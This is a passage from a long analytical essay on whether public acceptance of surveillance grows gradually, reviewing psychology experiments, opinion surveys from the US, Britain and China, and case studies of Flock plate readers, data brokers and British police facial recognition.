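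These experiments show that a smooth trend makes less of an impression than the same trend split into a before and an after. They are not evidence that people forget how things used to be, because participants could see the whole history on the chart. The finding matters for the claim that freedom can disappear without a rupture, since whether people see a break depends partly on what someone chooses to count. The number of cameras in a city rises a little each year, like the temperatures on the chart, but whether a person can still cross the city by train without giving their name is a yes-or-no question, more like the lake data.

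Studies of the weather people live with provide better evidence of a true baseline shift. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed a very large number of Twitter posts and found that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. Their idea of normal weather seemed to rest on roughly the previous two to eight years. But their posts still became gloomier in such weather, which suggests that public silence about surveillance may not mean approval either.

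People's standards can shift too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to object to innocent ones.

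The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told others to be consistent, even if they paid them for it. It also appeared both in people who saw blue dots become rare gradually and in those who saw an abrupt change, so small steps were not necessary for it.

In these experiments people became more sensitive to a problem as it became rarer, which is the opposite of normalisation. This could explain why people in a country with few abuses get angry about minor ones. But when blue dots became more common, people became stricter about what counted as blue. People who live with many serious intrusions might similarly stop seeing minor ones as intrusions.

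It would be unwise to conclude much from this, partly because judging a government is much more complicated than judging a dot. Also, when people look for something rare, such as cancerous cells in a blood sample, they typically become less willing to say they have found it, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. The direction of the shift can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Citizens rarely learn whether a particular search of their records was an abuse, so in this respect they are more like Levari's participants than a trainee whose supervisor corrects every mistake.

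### Coming round to a rule once it is in force

There is better evidence that people accept measures after they take effect than that they fail to notice small steps. Part of this acceptance is rationalisation, or viewing a rule or condition more favourably because it is now in force. Someone who likes a new law better after seeing it work is learning rather than rationalising. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure the change in attitudes before people have had time to learn much.

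In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's views in the days just before and just after three changes: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, a new smoking ban in Ontario, and Donald Trump's inauguration as US president. In all three cases, people rationalised the new situation more once it had begun. A few days is too short to discover how a ban or a presidency will turn out, so experience is a poor explanation for the shift. However, the samples were small, and Laurin preregistered only one of the three studies.

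Each of these changes took effect on a known date rather than gradually, and a presidential inauguration is a highly visible political event. People can therefore begin to accept something within days of a sudden, very public change, without smaller steps to prepare them.

How people respond to a restriction may depend largely on whether they think it is certain to take effect. In two experiments, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* compared restrictions that were certain to take effect with identical ones that had a small chance of falling through. Compared with a control group, participants who thought a restriction was certain viewed it more favourably and cared less about the freedom they would lose, while those who thought it might fall through viewed it less favourably and valued the freedom more. Psychologists call the second response reactance, the urge to resist restrictions on one's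 freedom.

In these experiments, people first came to believe that they couldn't avoid a restriction, and that belief made them like it more. The popular account of gradual normalisation reverses this order, with people accepting a measure before they find out that they can't undo it. If the experimental result holds in politics, a government could make a surveillance law more acceptable by making it look final, and opponents could sustain resistance by keeping a court case or a repeal bill alive, even if it will probably fail. An expiry date might also sustain opposition by reminding people that the law could still end.

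Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) used much larger samples in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, with survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. They studied policies that change the rules for everyone, such as car bans and vaccination mandates. According to IFLScience's *Outrage is short lived*, half the participants in the experiments gave their views on planned measures and half on measures they believed were already in force. Reactance was stronger towards planned measures in both the surveys and the experiments, whatever people thought about the issue.

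Granulo and his colleagues found that people considering a planned measure think mostly about what they personally will lose. Once it is in force, they think less about these losses and give more weight to the benefits to society. When the researchers drew attention to the benefits beforehand, people resisted less from the start. In a statement quoted by IFLScience, Granulo said that "resistance is less robust than many politicians fear".

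The result is strong, but people may show less reactance without approving of the measure, because they see less point in being angry about something they can no longer prevent. Participants were also only told that a rule already existed, so the experiments show how much that information matters but not how ten years under the rule would affect people. And many people share the aims of a vaccination mandate or a car ban. They might not accept a measure so easily if they rejected its purpose.

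If people do come to accept a measure this quickly, governments need small steps less than the gradualist thesis assumes. A government could announce one large measure, endure public anger until the measure takes effect, and then wait for the anger to fade. Yeung's experiment shows that voters may remove the government before then. Small steps may therefore be most useful to a government that faces an election soon, while one that has just won a secure majority can risk a large measure.

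Acceptance of one measure leads to further measures only if it also carries over to them. Someone who has come to support a ban on smoking in restaurants may still oppose a ban on smoking at home. These studies of rationalisation each cover only one rule, so they support the claim that people come to accept measures, but not the claim that this acceptance makes further measures more likely.

Few of the experiments concern surveillance. The closest is the one on intrusive questions, but there people chose what to tell a researcher about themselves, and they can't choose what a police camera records. Surveillance also differs from a smoking ban because smokers feel the loss on the first day, whereas drivers notice no loss when a camera starts reading number plates. On Granulo's account, opposition to the camera would be weaker from the start and so could decline less. It might also return years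 later if drivers heard that the police had used the records to stop people on their way to a demonstration.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe a city that wants number plate cameras, then permanent storage of the records, then face recognition. One group would vote on the whole package at once. A second would vote on the three parts one at a time, weeks apart. A third would do the same, but each new proposal would appear below a list of everything the city had already adopted. If small steps work because people lose track, the second group should approve more than the first, and the list should remove most of the difference. If people approve just as much with the list, they know how far the city has gone and are willing to go further.

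## Surveys of how opinion changes once monitoring is in place

In the experiments on smoking bans and car bans, people objected less once a rule was in force. If they react to surveillance the same way, approval of a system should rise after it starts running. To check this, researchers have to ask comparable samples the same question at different times. They can't tell from a single poll with 70% support whether support used to be 50% or 90%, and two polls with different wording can give different results even if nobody has changed their mind.

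### American opinion after the Snowden leaks

Two Pew Research Center polls from June 2013 show how much wording matters. In the first, held on 6–9 June, 56% of 1,004 adults called the NSA's tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism and 41% called it unacceptable (Texas Public Radio, 2013). In the second, which Pew published on 17 June, 48% approved and 47% disapproved. The second question also covered internet data, and its wording was "the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts" (Pew Research Center, *Table 4.6 NSA Surveillance*, 2014).

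In July 2013, 50% of Americans approved of this collection and 44% disapproved, according to Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013). By January 2014, seven months after the public learned of the programmes, approval had dropped to 40% and 53% were opposed, as Griffiths (2014) reported in *USA Today/Pew*.

This is the opposite of what gradual acceptance predicts, but it isn't a clean test, because newspapers were publishing new documents throughout and people may have been reacting to those rather than to the passing of time. FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015), an article about a later Pew survey, says that people's confidence in surveillance waned as they learned more. In July 2013, Pew described the same kind of programme in several ways and found more support when the description mentioned court approval or terrorism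 (Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance*, 2013).

A more recent YouGov poll, *What Americans think about privacy* (2025), bears on baseline shift. It found that 78% of Americans said government surveillance had increased over the past 25 years. Among adults under 45, who were at most teenagers in 2000, the figure was 67%, compared with 87% of older people. This gap is consistent with people judging the present against what they remember. But most of the younger group also reported an increase, so the old baseline has not disappeared.

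### British opinion on police facial recognition

The best repeated survey question about live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, comes from London. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) interviews about 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes. In the year to June 2026, 77% supported using the technology to identify violent criminals, down from 84% a year earlier, according to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* (2026). The survey's main yearly figures have a margin of error of about one point, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. In late 2022, MOPAC had found 80% support for identifying "serious" criminals. The wording was slightly different, and the survey was then moving back from telephone to face-to-face interviews, but the figures do not suggest that Londoners became more supportive of the technology over this period.

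Distrust of the police might explain at least part of the recent seven-point fall in support for facial recognition. In October 2025 the BBC broadcast an undercover documentary about officers at Charing Cross police station, and MOPAC recorded a sharp drop in trust over the next two weeks. Over the year, trust fell from 74% to 70%. In 2022, Londoners who distrusted the police were about 25 points less likely to support facial recognition. If that gap still holds, the four-point fall in trust would account for only about one of the seven points. The documentary may also have made people who still trust the police more cautious about giving them new tools.

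*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reports a survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, which the two institutes repeated two years later with 3,513 people. Perceived benefits stayed stable for most of the six uses of AI covered in both surveys, but concern rose for five, including police facial recognition (NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?*). In the second survey, 39% were concerned about police facial recognition, though on balance people still saw more benefit than cause for concern (Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025). Familiarity with particular systems can't explain much of the change, because the sharpest rise in concern, from 44% to 59%, was about software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, which only 18% of people had heard of. ChatGPT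 came out between the two surveys, and people may have become more worried about AI in general.

Two other British polls, taken about a year apart, both recorded 64% support, but their questions differed, so the matching figures don't show that opinion stayed the same. In January 2025, 64% of 3,920 people in England and Wales supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In February 2026, 64% of 970 people supported the purchase of 40 new facial recognition vans and 17% opposed it, according to Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026).

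The Home Office survey also shows that people who reject a technology in general may accept it for particular uses. Of the 306 people who said the police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects, 54% then accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism. Only 30% still rejected it for every offence on the list. Public First's *London and technology poll June 2026* (2026) found that 33% of Londoners supported police use of AI in general, yet Londoners backed most of the specific uses. A government that proposes one use at a time can therefore expect more support than one that asks for a general power, even if nobody's standards change between proposals.

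Police leaders can also cite support for a narrow use of a technology when they want a wider one. In 2026, as he prepared to introduce facial recognition in crime hotspots across the West End, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, said that around 80% of Londoners supported the technology (Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). That is close to MOPAC's figure for violent criminals. But in the Home Office survey, only 61% accepted live facial recognition in shopping centres and high streets, and 37% on residential streets.

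### Trading rights for safety during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments restricted movement and traced people's contacts. Opinion data from those months can help show whether people's willingness to give up rights depended on the danger or outlasted it. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) used around 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries and found that people more exposed to health risks were more willing to give up civil liberties.

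The 2020 version of Alsan and colleagues' paper reports that this willingness changed over the course of the pandemic, but its elasticity with respect to perceived risk stayed roughly constant. This elasticity is the percentage change in willingness that goes with a 1% change in perceived risk. If it were 0.5, a 10% fall in perceived risk would go with a 5% fall in willingness, whether in April or September.

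Willingness should therefore have fallen as people felt safer. This is indirect evidence against the idea that they had simply got used to the restrictions, but a constant elasticity would also fit people slowly becoming willing to give up more at any given level of fear. The 2020 version already included 480,000 of the responses, collected before any country had begun mass vaccination, so the data mostly describe opinion during the emergency, not after it.

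In a later experiment, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan and colleagues surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. These people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run, but no more supportive of democratic procedures in general. Some of the earlier willingness evidently came from people who hadn't thought much about how governments might use such powers.

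### Chinese social credit

China's social credit systems, some run by companies and others by local governments, rate people and businesses on their trustworthiness and reward or punish them accordingly. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed Chinese internet users and found that 80% approved of the systems, according to *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by MERICS, a German research institute. A single survey can't show whether approval had grown over time or had been high from the start.

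About 43% of respondents lived in a place with a government pilot, but only 11% of those people knew they were part of one. More than 80% of all respondents used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit. Much of the approval may therefore have been for a company's app rather than a government scheme that could punish people.

Kostka later tested this with Xu Xu and Xun Cao. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), they surveyed 750 college students in three regions. Telling some of them how the state could use social credit for repression significantly reduced their support. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China, people support the systems partly because the state hides their repressive uses. Digital repression is easy to hide because it targets individuals and censors can suppress news about it.

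A second doubt is that people may have hidden their real views. Direct questions about Chinese politics tend to produce very high figures. Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects several, including 94.6% trust in the government in 2018. Researchers can estimate how much people are hiding with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the social credit system". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, this implies that about 60% support the system. If 80% say they support it when asked directly, about 20 percentage points of that support are pretence.

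List experiments are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about eight points, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. People may also suspect a trick. Still, when Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran list experiments in China in 2020, they estimated support for the Communist Party at 50% to 70%, although more than 90% of people expressed support when asked directly. If people hid as much about social credit, real approval would still be around 40% to 60%.

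The student experiment suggests that fear does not fully explain why people express support. If students had only been pretending to approve, reading about repression should have made them report more support, but they reported less. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* finds that Communist Party members are less likely to support the systems, even though they might seem to have more to lose by saying so. Perhaps they feel safer speaking freely, or resent the extra scrutiny.

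### Resignation, and how to tell it from approval

Kostka's respondents were hardly worried that the government might misuse their data, but most were convinced that Chinese intelligence could get hold of it (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*). Some may have been content, and others may have seen no point in worrying. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for what happens when people want to control what digital companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response and argue that companies encourage it through routine practices, such as using the name "privacy policy" for a document that explains how they share people's data.

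Turow and his colleagues measured resignation in a 2015 American survey. About 84% of respondents said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, 65% said they had come to accept that they had little, and 58% said both. Someone who saw only that these people kept using websites might have thought they didn't mind what marketers learned about them.

A survey needs several questions to separate the states of mind that can lie behind public calm:

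| State of mind | Knows about the system? | Wants it? | Thinks people could stop it? | Answer to an indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Same as the direct answer |
| Resignation | Yes | No | No | Same as the direct answer |
| Ignorance | No | No settled view | Hasn't considered it | Same as the direct answer |
| Fear | Yes | No, but says yes | Yes or no | Less favourable |

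Interviewers have to ask what people know about a monitoring system before describing it, because the description would inform them. New information can then help to distinguish people who approve of the system from those who are resigned to it or know little about it. News of abuse should change the minds of people who knew little, while news that a campaign had shut down a similar system should matter most to the resigned. A person can belong to more than one of these groups, and resignation may turn into approval, since experiments have found that people view a restriction more favourably once they think it is certain.

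### Recording equipment in Finnish homes

For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged the residents' use of computers, phones, televisions and store loyalty cards. According to the study's press release, reposted on a privacy website by Dissent (2012), the twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires about stress and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

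All but one of the participants found the surveillance annoying or worse, and one household left after six months because it had become unbearable. Nearly all the others adapted by changing what they did in front of the equipment, for example by hiding from the cameras when undressed. They still wanted privacy and had found ways to keep some of it, though from outside this would have looked much like acceptance.

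Twelve people are far too few to show how common such reactions are. They also volunteered through an internet advertisement, and one of the researchers, Petri Myllymäki, acknowledged in *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) that the sample might be biased. People who agree to cameras in their homes probably mind them less than most, which makes their discomfort more striking. But they could leave the study at any time, and their recordings went to researchers rather than the police.

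### What lies behind the calm in each country

British data point mainly to approval, though many people know little about the technology. Only 25% of respondents to the Home Office survey had heard more than a little about police use of facial recognition beforehand. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a 2025 survey conducted with the civil liberties group Liberty, found that people had little awareness of how few rules govern it. Some people also seem resigned, since Londoners in focus groups for The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) treated AI as inevitable. Fear seems less common, although 21% of people told the Home Office that they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live facial recognition.

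Many British supporters also seem to know where the technology could lead. In a poll by Opinium, almost 60% of Britons called live facial recognition a step towards a surveillance state (McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*). Combined with the 64% who supported the new vans, this implies that at least a fifth of people held both views, if the two samples represent the same public. These people have noticed the gradual change and might dislike where it is heading, but they still want the next step.

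Resignation is more plausible in the United States. In January 2014, when 53% disapproved of the NSA's data collection, a Rasmussen poll that Griffiths also cites found that 68% expected the agency's phone spying to stay the same or increase. At least 21% must have held both views, again assuming comparable samples. But people can expect a programme to continue without thinking resistance is pointless, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records the following year.

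Ignorance is the best-supported explanation for approval in China, because few people knew about their local pilot and support fell when students learned more. Fear probably inflates the figures as well. Some of the approval is likely to be real, since three-quarters of Kostka's respondents thought Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit would help.

There is less evidence about how opinion changes over time than about states of mind. Pew's results for the same question span only seven months, and MOPAC's results for identical wording span a little longer. In both, opinion moved against surveillance. Support for police biometrics in Scotland rose from 61% in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing*, but the Scottish police were still considering whether to adopt live facial recognition, so people can't have come to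 accept it by living with it. In another Scottish survey, 49% were comfortable with police using live facial recognition and 48% were uncomfortable (Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*). None of these surveys covers the decades over which a baseline shift is supposed to happen.

Acceptance also varies between groups within a country, which national averages don't show. In Britain, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public overall. In all 15 countries that Alsan and colleagues studied, people disadvantaged by income, education or race were less willing than others to give up rights. In China, wealthier, better-educated and urban people were the most supportive of social credit. A majority can be sincerely comfortable with a system partly because its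 members expect the police to use it on other people.

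## Deployed systems: how cameras, plate readers and databases gained new uses

Londoners who told pollsters that the police could use facial recognition to find violent criminals were approving only one of the technology's many uses. Contracts, search logs and court cases can show how far the use of such systems later expanded beyond what officials first announced.

### Six systems in six countries

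The broadest comparison so far is by Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, who studied six AI systems:

- Flock Safety's number plate readers in the United States
- police facial recognition vans in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
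- Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow metro

They divided each system's life into ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and launch to oversight and its current state. For each stage they collected public evidence such as tenders, audits, leaked screenshots, testimony and news reports. They then looked for features that supported any of six practices they associate with authoritarian rule, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything.

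Most features of the systems did not differ much between democracies and autocracies, contrary to expectations. The American, British, Chinese and Russian systems all drew on many linked databases. Safeguards failed in democracies too. Israeli analysts were supposed to check each target that Lavender suggested, but reportedly spent about 20 seconds confirming that the person was male. American police have to give a reason for each search of Flock's data, and many gave reasons too vague to audit.

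Sania and colleagues also found that a system can be dangerous without central control. Homeowners' associations, businesses and police forces each run their own Flock cameras and can share the data. Where state law bars federal agents from getting the data directly, they can ask a friendly local officer for it. Flock can't detect abuse by its users, and no single authority can switch the network off.

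But Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices, so they were likely to find something worrying in every country. They left features that restrain those practices, such as independent courts, for later research. Britain and Xinjiang both link police databases, but only Xinjiang has used them to detain people en masse. The comparison shows that the systems share parts, but not that they have similar effects.

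The evidence is also uneven. The researchers used English-language sources, read most of them in July and August 2025, and found more about the technical workings of the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's. They mention that authoritarianism can advance incrementally, but they don't track when each system gained each use, so their study can't test that claim.

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems to have been formally abandoned. Amsterdam dropped it after audits found bias and the city's tests showed that it performed worse than the existing process. Lavender may no longer be in use, and the other four systems were still expanding.

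### Flock's plate readers

Flock Safety, founded in 2017, began by selling plate readers to gated communities, according to Techdirt's *Flock stories*, a very hostile account of the company. The stated purpose was to catch car thieves and other criminals. Residents and their associations decided whether to install the cameras, and most drivers who passed them had no say.

*Partners in Surveillance*, an article from around 2021, describes how the company then linked the cameras in a network called Talon, which let police search cameras outside their own area, including many that belonged to civilians. Talon collected up to 500 million scans a month. Officers could search for a car by its colour or roof rack as well as its plate, and the system alerted them when a car on a watchlist went by.

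*What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, 2026), puts the number of Flock cameras at more than 100,000. That figure comes from volunteers who map the cameras, because Flock and its competitors don't publish their locations (SlashGear, *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*). American plate readers, most of them Flock's, make around 20 billion scans a month (Boing Boing, *License plate cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month*). This is about 40 times Talon's figure, or roughly 70 scans a month for every registered vehicle in the country. Flock's products have also begun to cover pedestrians and drone footage (Hively, 2026, *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*).

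The use of plate data for immigration enforcement caused the most opposition. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that local officers were searching the national network on behalf of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, thought this should have surprised no one, since the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he works, had reported in 2019 that ICE was using a competitor's plate data. Over the summer of 2025, a University of Washington researcher found hundreds if not thousands of searches by the US Border Patrol in the logs of local police departments, some with reasons as vague as "investigation" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The searches alarmed local officials in Washington state, which restricts what its police can share with immigration agents.

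Many of the local police departments that had bought the cameras hadn't decided to help ICE, but a default setting or an officer's favour to a colleague could still give ICE access to their data. Flock told *The Atlantic* that it was the only major plate reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Even if that is true, it reveals very little about who sees the data. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, reports Flock's statement alongside the ACLU's finding that officers had entered "hehehe" and "LOL" as reasons for searches.

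Some claims about the scale of this cooperation go beyond the evidence. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE and that this can include sharing Flock data, but not all of them may do so. It is also unclear how many arrests the searches led to.

Police have also used the network for other purposes. *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* draws on records EFF obtained of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches concerned protests. Even 1,000 would be only about one in 12,000, though others with vague stated reasons may also have concerned protests. In Texas, an officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Investigators have also caught officers using the cameras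 to stalk former partners.

Almost none of this needed new cameras. Officers could search existing records. They could also use the "hotlists" of vehicles that the plate readers check, as Maass explains in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026).

Councils may struggle to find out what the systems they are buying can do. In April 2026 a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system could produce heat maps of where a vehicle had been. The company's chief information security officer said it did not create a heat map of anyone's movements. Marlow and Stanley (2026), in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, accuse the company of lying. Whether or not the software produces heat maps, Seets notes that networked plate readers can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks.

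For about eight years Flock expanded largely gradually and met little opposition, which makes it one of the best examples of what gradualists describe. The most disputed use of its system, immigration enforcement, came soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began a campaign of mass deportation. As with the Dutch population register, a system built for ordinary purposes was later used by someone else for a different one. But in the United States control changed through a regular election rather than an invasion. Many Americans would also consider enforcing immigration law a legitimate use of police data, so this is a much less clear case of abuse.

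People objected once they knew. About three dozen members of Congress wrote to ICE in October 2026 about what they called the "quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system", and some cities cancelled their contracts. Objecting may be risky. That month, 404 Media reported that an Orange County fusion centre (an office where police agencies share intelligence) had told officers to watch for suspicious behaviour by people who opposed Flock, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) from Crow's Nest, a daily digest of surveillance news.

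### Data that governments buy

Governments may be able to buy data that they can't demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from their phone company. Several federal agencies decided that the ruling didn't apply to location data that anyone could buy. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ICE and Customs and Border Protection were buying such data from a broker and using it to find people.

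The data starts with an ordinary phone app, such as a weather forecast or a game, which records the phone's position along with an advertising number that doesn't include the owner's name. Advertising companies pass the records on to brokers, who sell them. If a phone spends most nights at one house and most weekdays at one restaurant, a buyer who also has address records can usually work out who owns the phone and where that person works, which neither set of records would show alone.

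*American Dragnet* (2022), a Georgetown University report, estimated that ICE could locate three in four American adults through utility records. When people connected electricity or gas at a new home, the utility companies recorded their new addresses, and a data broker sold ICE access to these records. People who signed up for heating had not meaningfully consented to the use of their data for immigration enforcement.

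In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had broken privacy rules when they used commercial location data. The purchases and violations are well documented, but it is harder to find out how many arrests the data led to, since an arrest report may mention only the address where officers found someone.

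ICE now combines public and private records with social media monitoring and plate readers, according to Hernandez's *How Flock surveillance goes beyond license plate readers to target immigrants*. Lawmakers have tried to restrict the sale of personal data. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't pass it. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against selling precise location data (Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026)).

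This happened gradually, but I wouldn't say people accepted it, because most of those who used the apps didn't know who would buy their records. Private companies had already collected the data by the time the government started buying it, so no official ever had to propose and defend a national location database.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police announced most of their steps in advance, and campaigners fought nearly all of them.

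| Date | Step | Stated purpose | Who decided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | First London trial, at the Notting Hill Carnival | Finding wanted people in a crowd | Metropolitan Police (the Met) | Civil liberties groups objected |
| June 2017 | Trial at the Champions League final in Cardiff | Security at a major event | South Wales Police | A Cardiff resident, Ed Bridges, later sued over the force's use |
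| January 2020 | London moves from trials to regular use | Finding people wanted for serious crimes | The Met | Campaigners called for a ban |
| August 2025 | Ten new vans for seven forces | Catching "high-harm" offenders | Home Office | Campaigners said there was no proper law |
| October 2025 | Six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon | Finding people on a watchlist | The Met | Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, wanted a halt until Parliament legislated |
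| 2026 | Railway trial, later extended to the Underground | Finding wanted people at stations | British Transport Police | Privacy groups said it treated the public like suspects |
| December 2026 | Fixed cameras planned for Oxford Street | Finding wanted suspects | The Met | Liberty called for a pause |

Bridges won in August 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court didn't ban the technology, and the force later started using it again after rewriting its policies. The most successful legal challenge in the sequence changed the rules and delayed one force, but didn't stop the technology from spreading.

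The watchlist has expanded along with the cameras. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven who had broken their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 were on the list because the police wanted to check on them. This is a different use from finding fugitives, though many people would approve of it, and a passer-by could not have known from looking at the cameras that their use had changed.

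Private watchlists are also becoming part of the system. Facewatch, a company that helps shops recognise people they suspect of theft, plans to alert police about four seconds after certain people walk in (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). Civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation". A shopkeeper's suspicion could then bring the police even if no court or police officer had put the person on a list.

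Use of facial recognition may also grow in football. The head of Police Scotland said in October 2026 that using live facial recognition against football disorder was under "active consideration" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder*). That month the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (بوابة الشروق) reported that police would use special technology at Chelsea's Premier League match against Tottenham, though its headline didn't specify facial recognition. The Met had already used facial recognition around Arsenal's match against Tottenham in September 2023. Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts* nevertheless says that the Premier League has not widely adopted the technology, and urges people to debate it before it becomes entrenched.

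Britain is only now preparing a law specific to facial recognition, ten years after the first trial. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law limiting the technology to places where officers believe wanted people could be present, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it. But the government had already paid for three times as many vans, and the Met had announced its fixed cameras. Akiko Hart, the director of Liberty, objected to this order of events in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026). Parliament will find a working system harder to refuse than a proposal, for the reasons Volokh gives.

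This expansion was gradual and public. The police called several of the steps trials, which made them sound provisional, but opponents noticed every step and still lost. Gradualists who think resistance fails because nobody sees what is happening therefore need another explanation for this case. The simplest, which fits the British surveys, is that most people wanted the cameras.

### What the police gain

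Police had some reason to want the cameras. During the Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Home Office says the suspects included people wanted for rape and kidnap. Across London, the Met credited live facial recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

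Crime in the Croydon pilot area fell 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell 21%. These figures are encouraging but don't show that the cameras caused the fall. Crime might have dropped anyway, or moved a few streets away, and the Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras.

The railway trial went much worse. British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces, got one false match and arrested nobody, according to *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026). Croydon and the railways had similar numbers of passers-by, so the benefit must depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist. The force's next decision will show whether a trial can lead police to reject the technology.

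Controlled studies of ordinary cameras find moderate benefits. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% more in areas with cameras than in areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. In a 2011 experiment on plate readers, Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly chose which crime hot spots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia got patrols with readers. They found no reduction in crime. However, the experiment took place before Flock's national network existed, and readers can help solve crimes without deterring them. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with over a million investigations in 2025, but those investigations might have succeeded without the cameras.

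There is less research on facial recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities and found that serious violence, especially murder, fell more where police adopted the technology. The researchers couldn't assign it at random, so the cities that adopted it may also have been improving their policing in other ways.

Facial recognition has also become far more accurate. At the 2017 final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned over three million faces and got 2,077 alerts, of which ten were wrong. If fixed cameras in central London scanned 300,000 faces a day, the Met's recent rate would mean about one false alert a day. In tests that the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023, one setting produced a false alert for every 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, the same cameras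 would produce 50 false alerts a day. The Met uses a stricter setting, which produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

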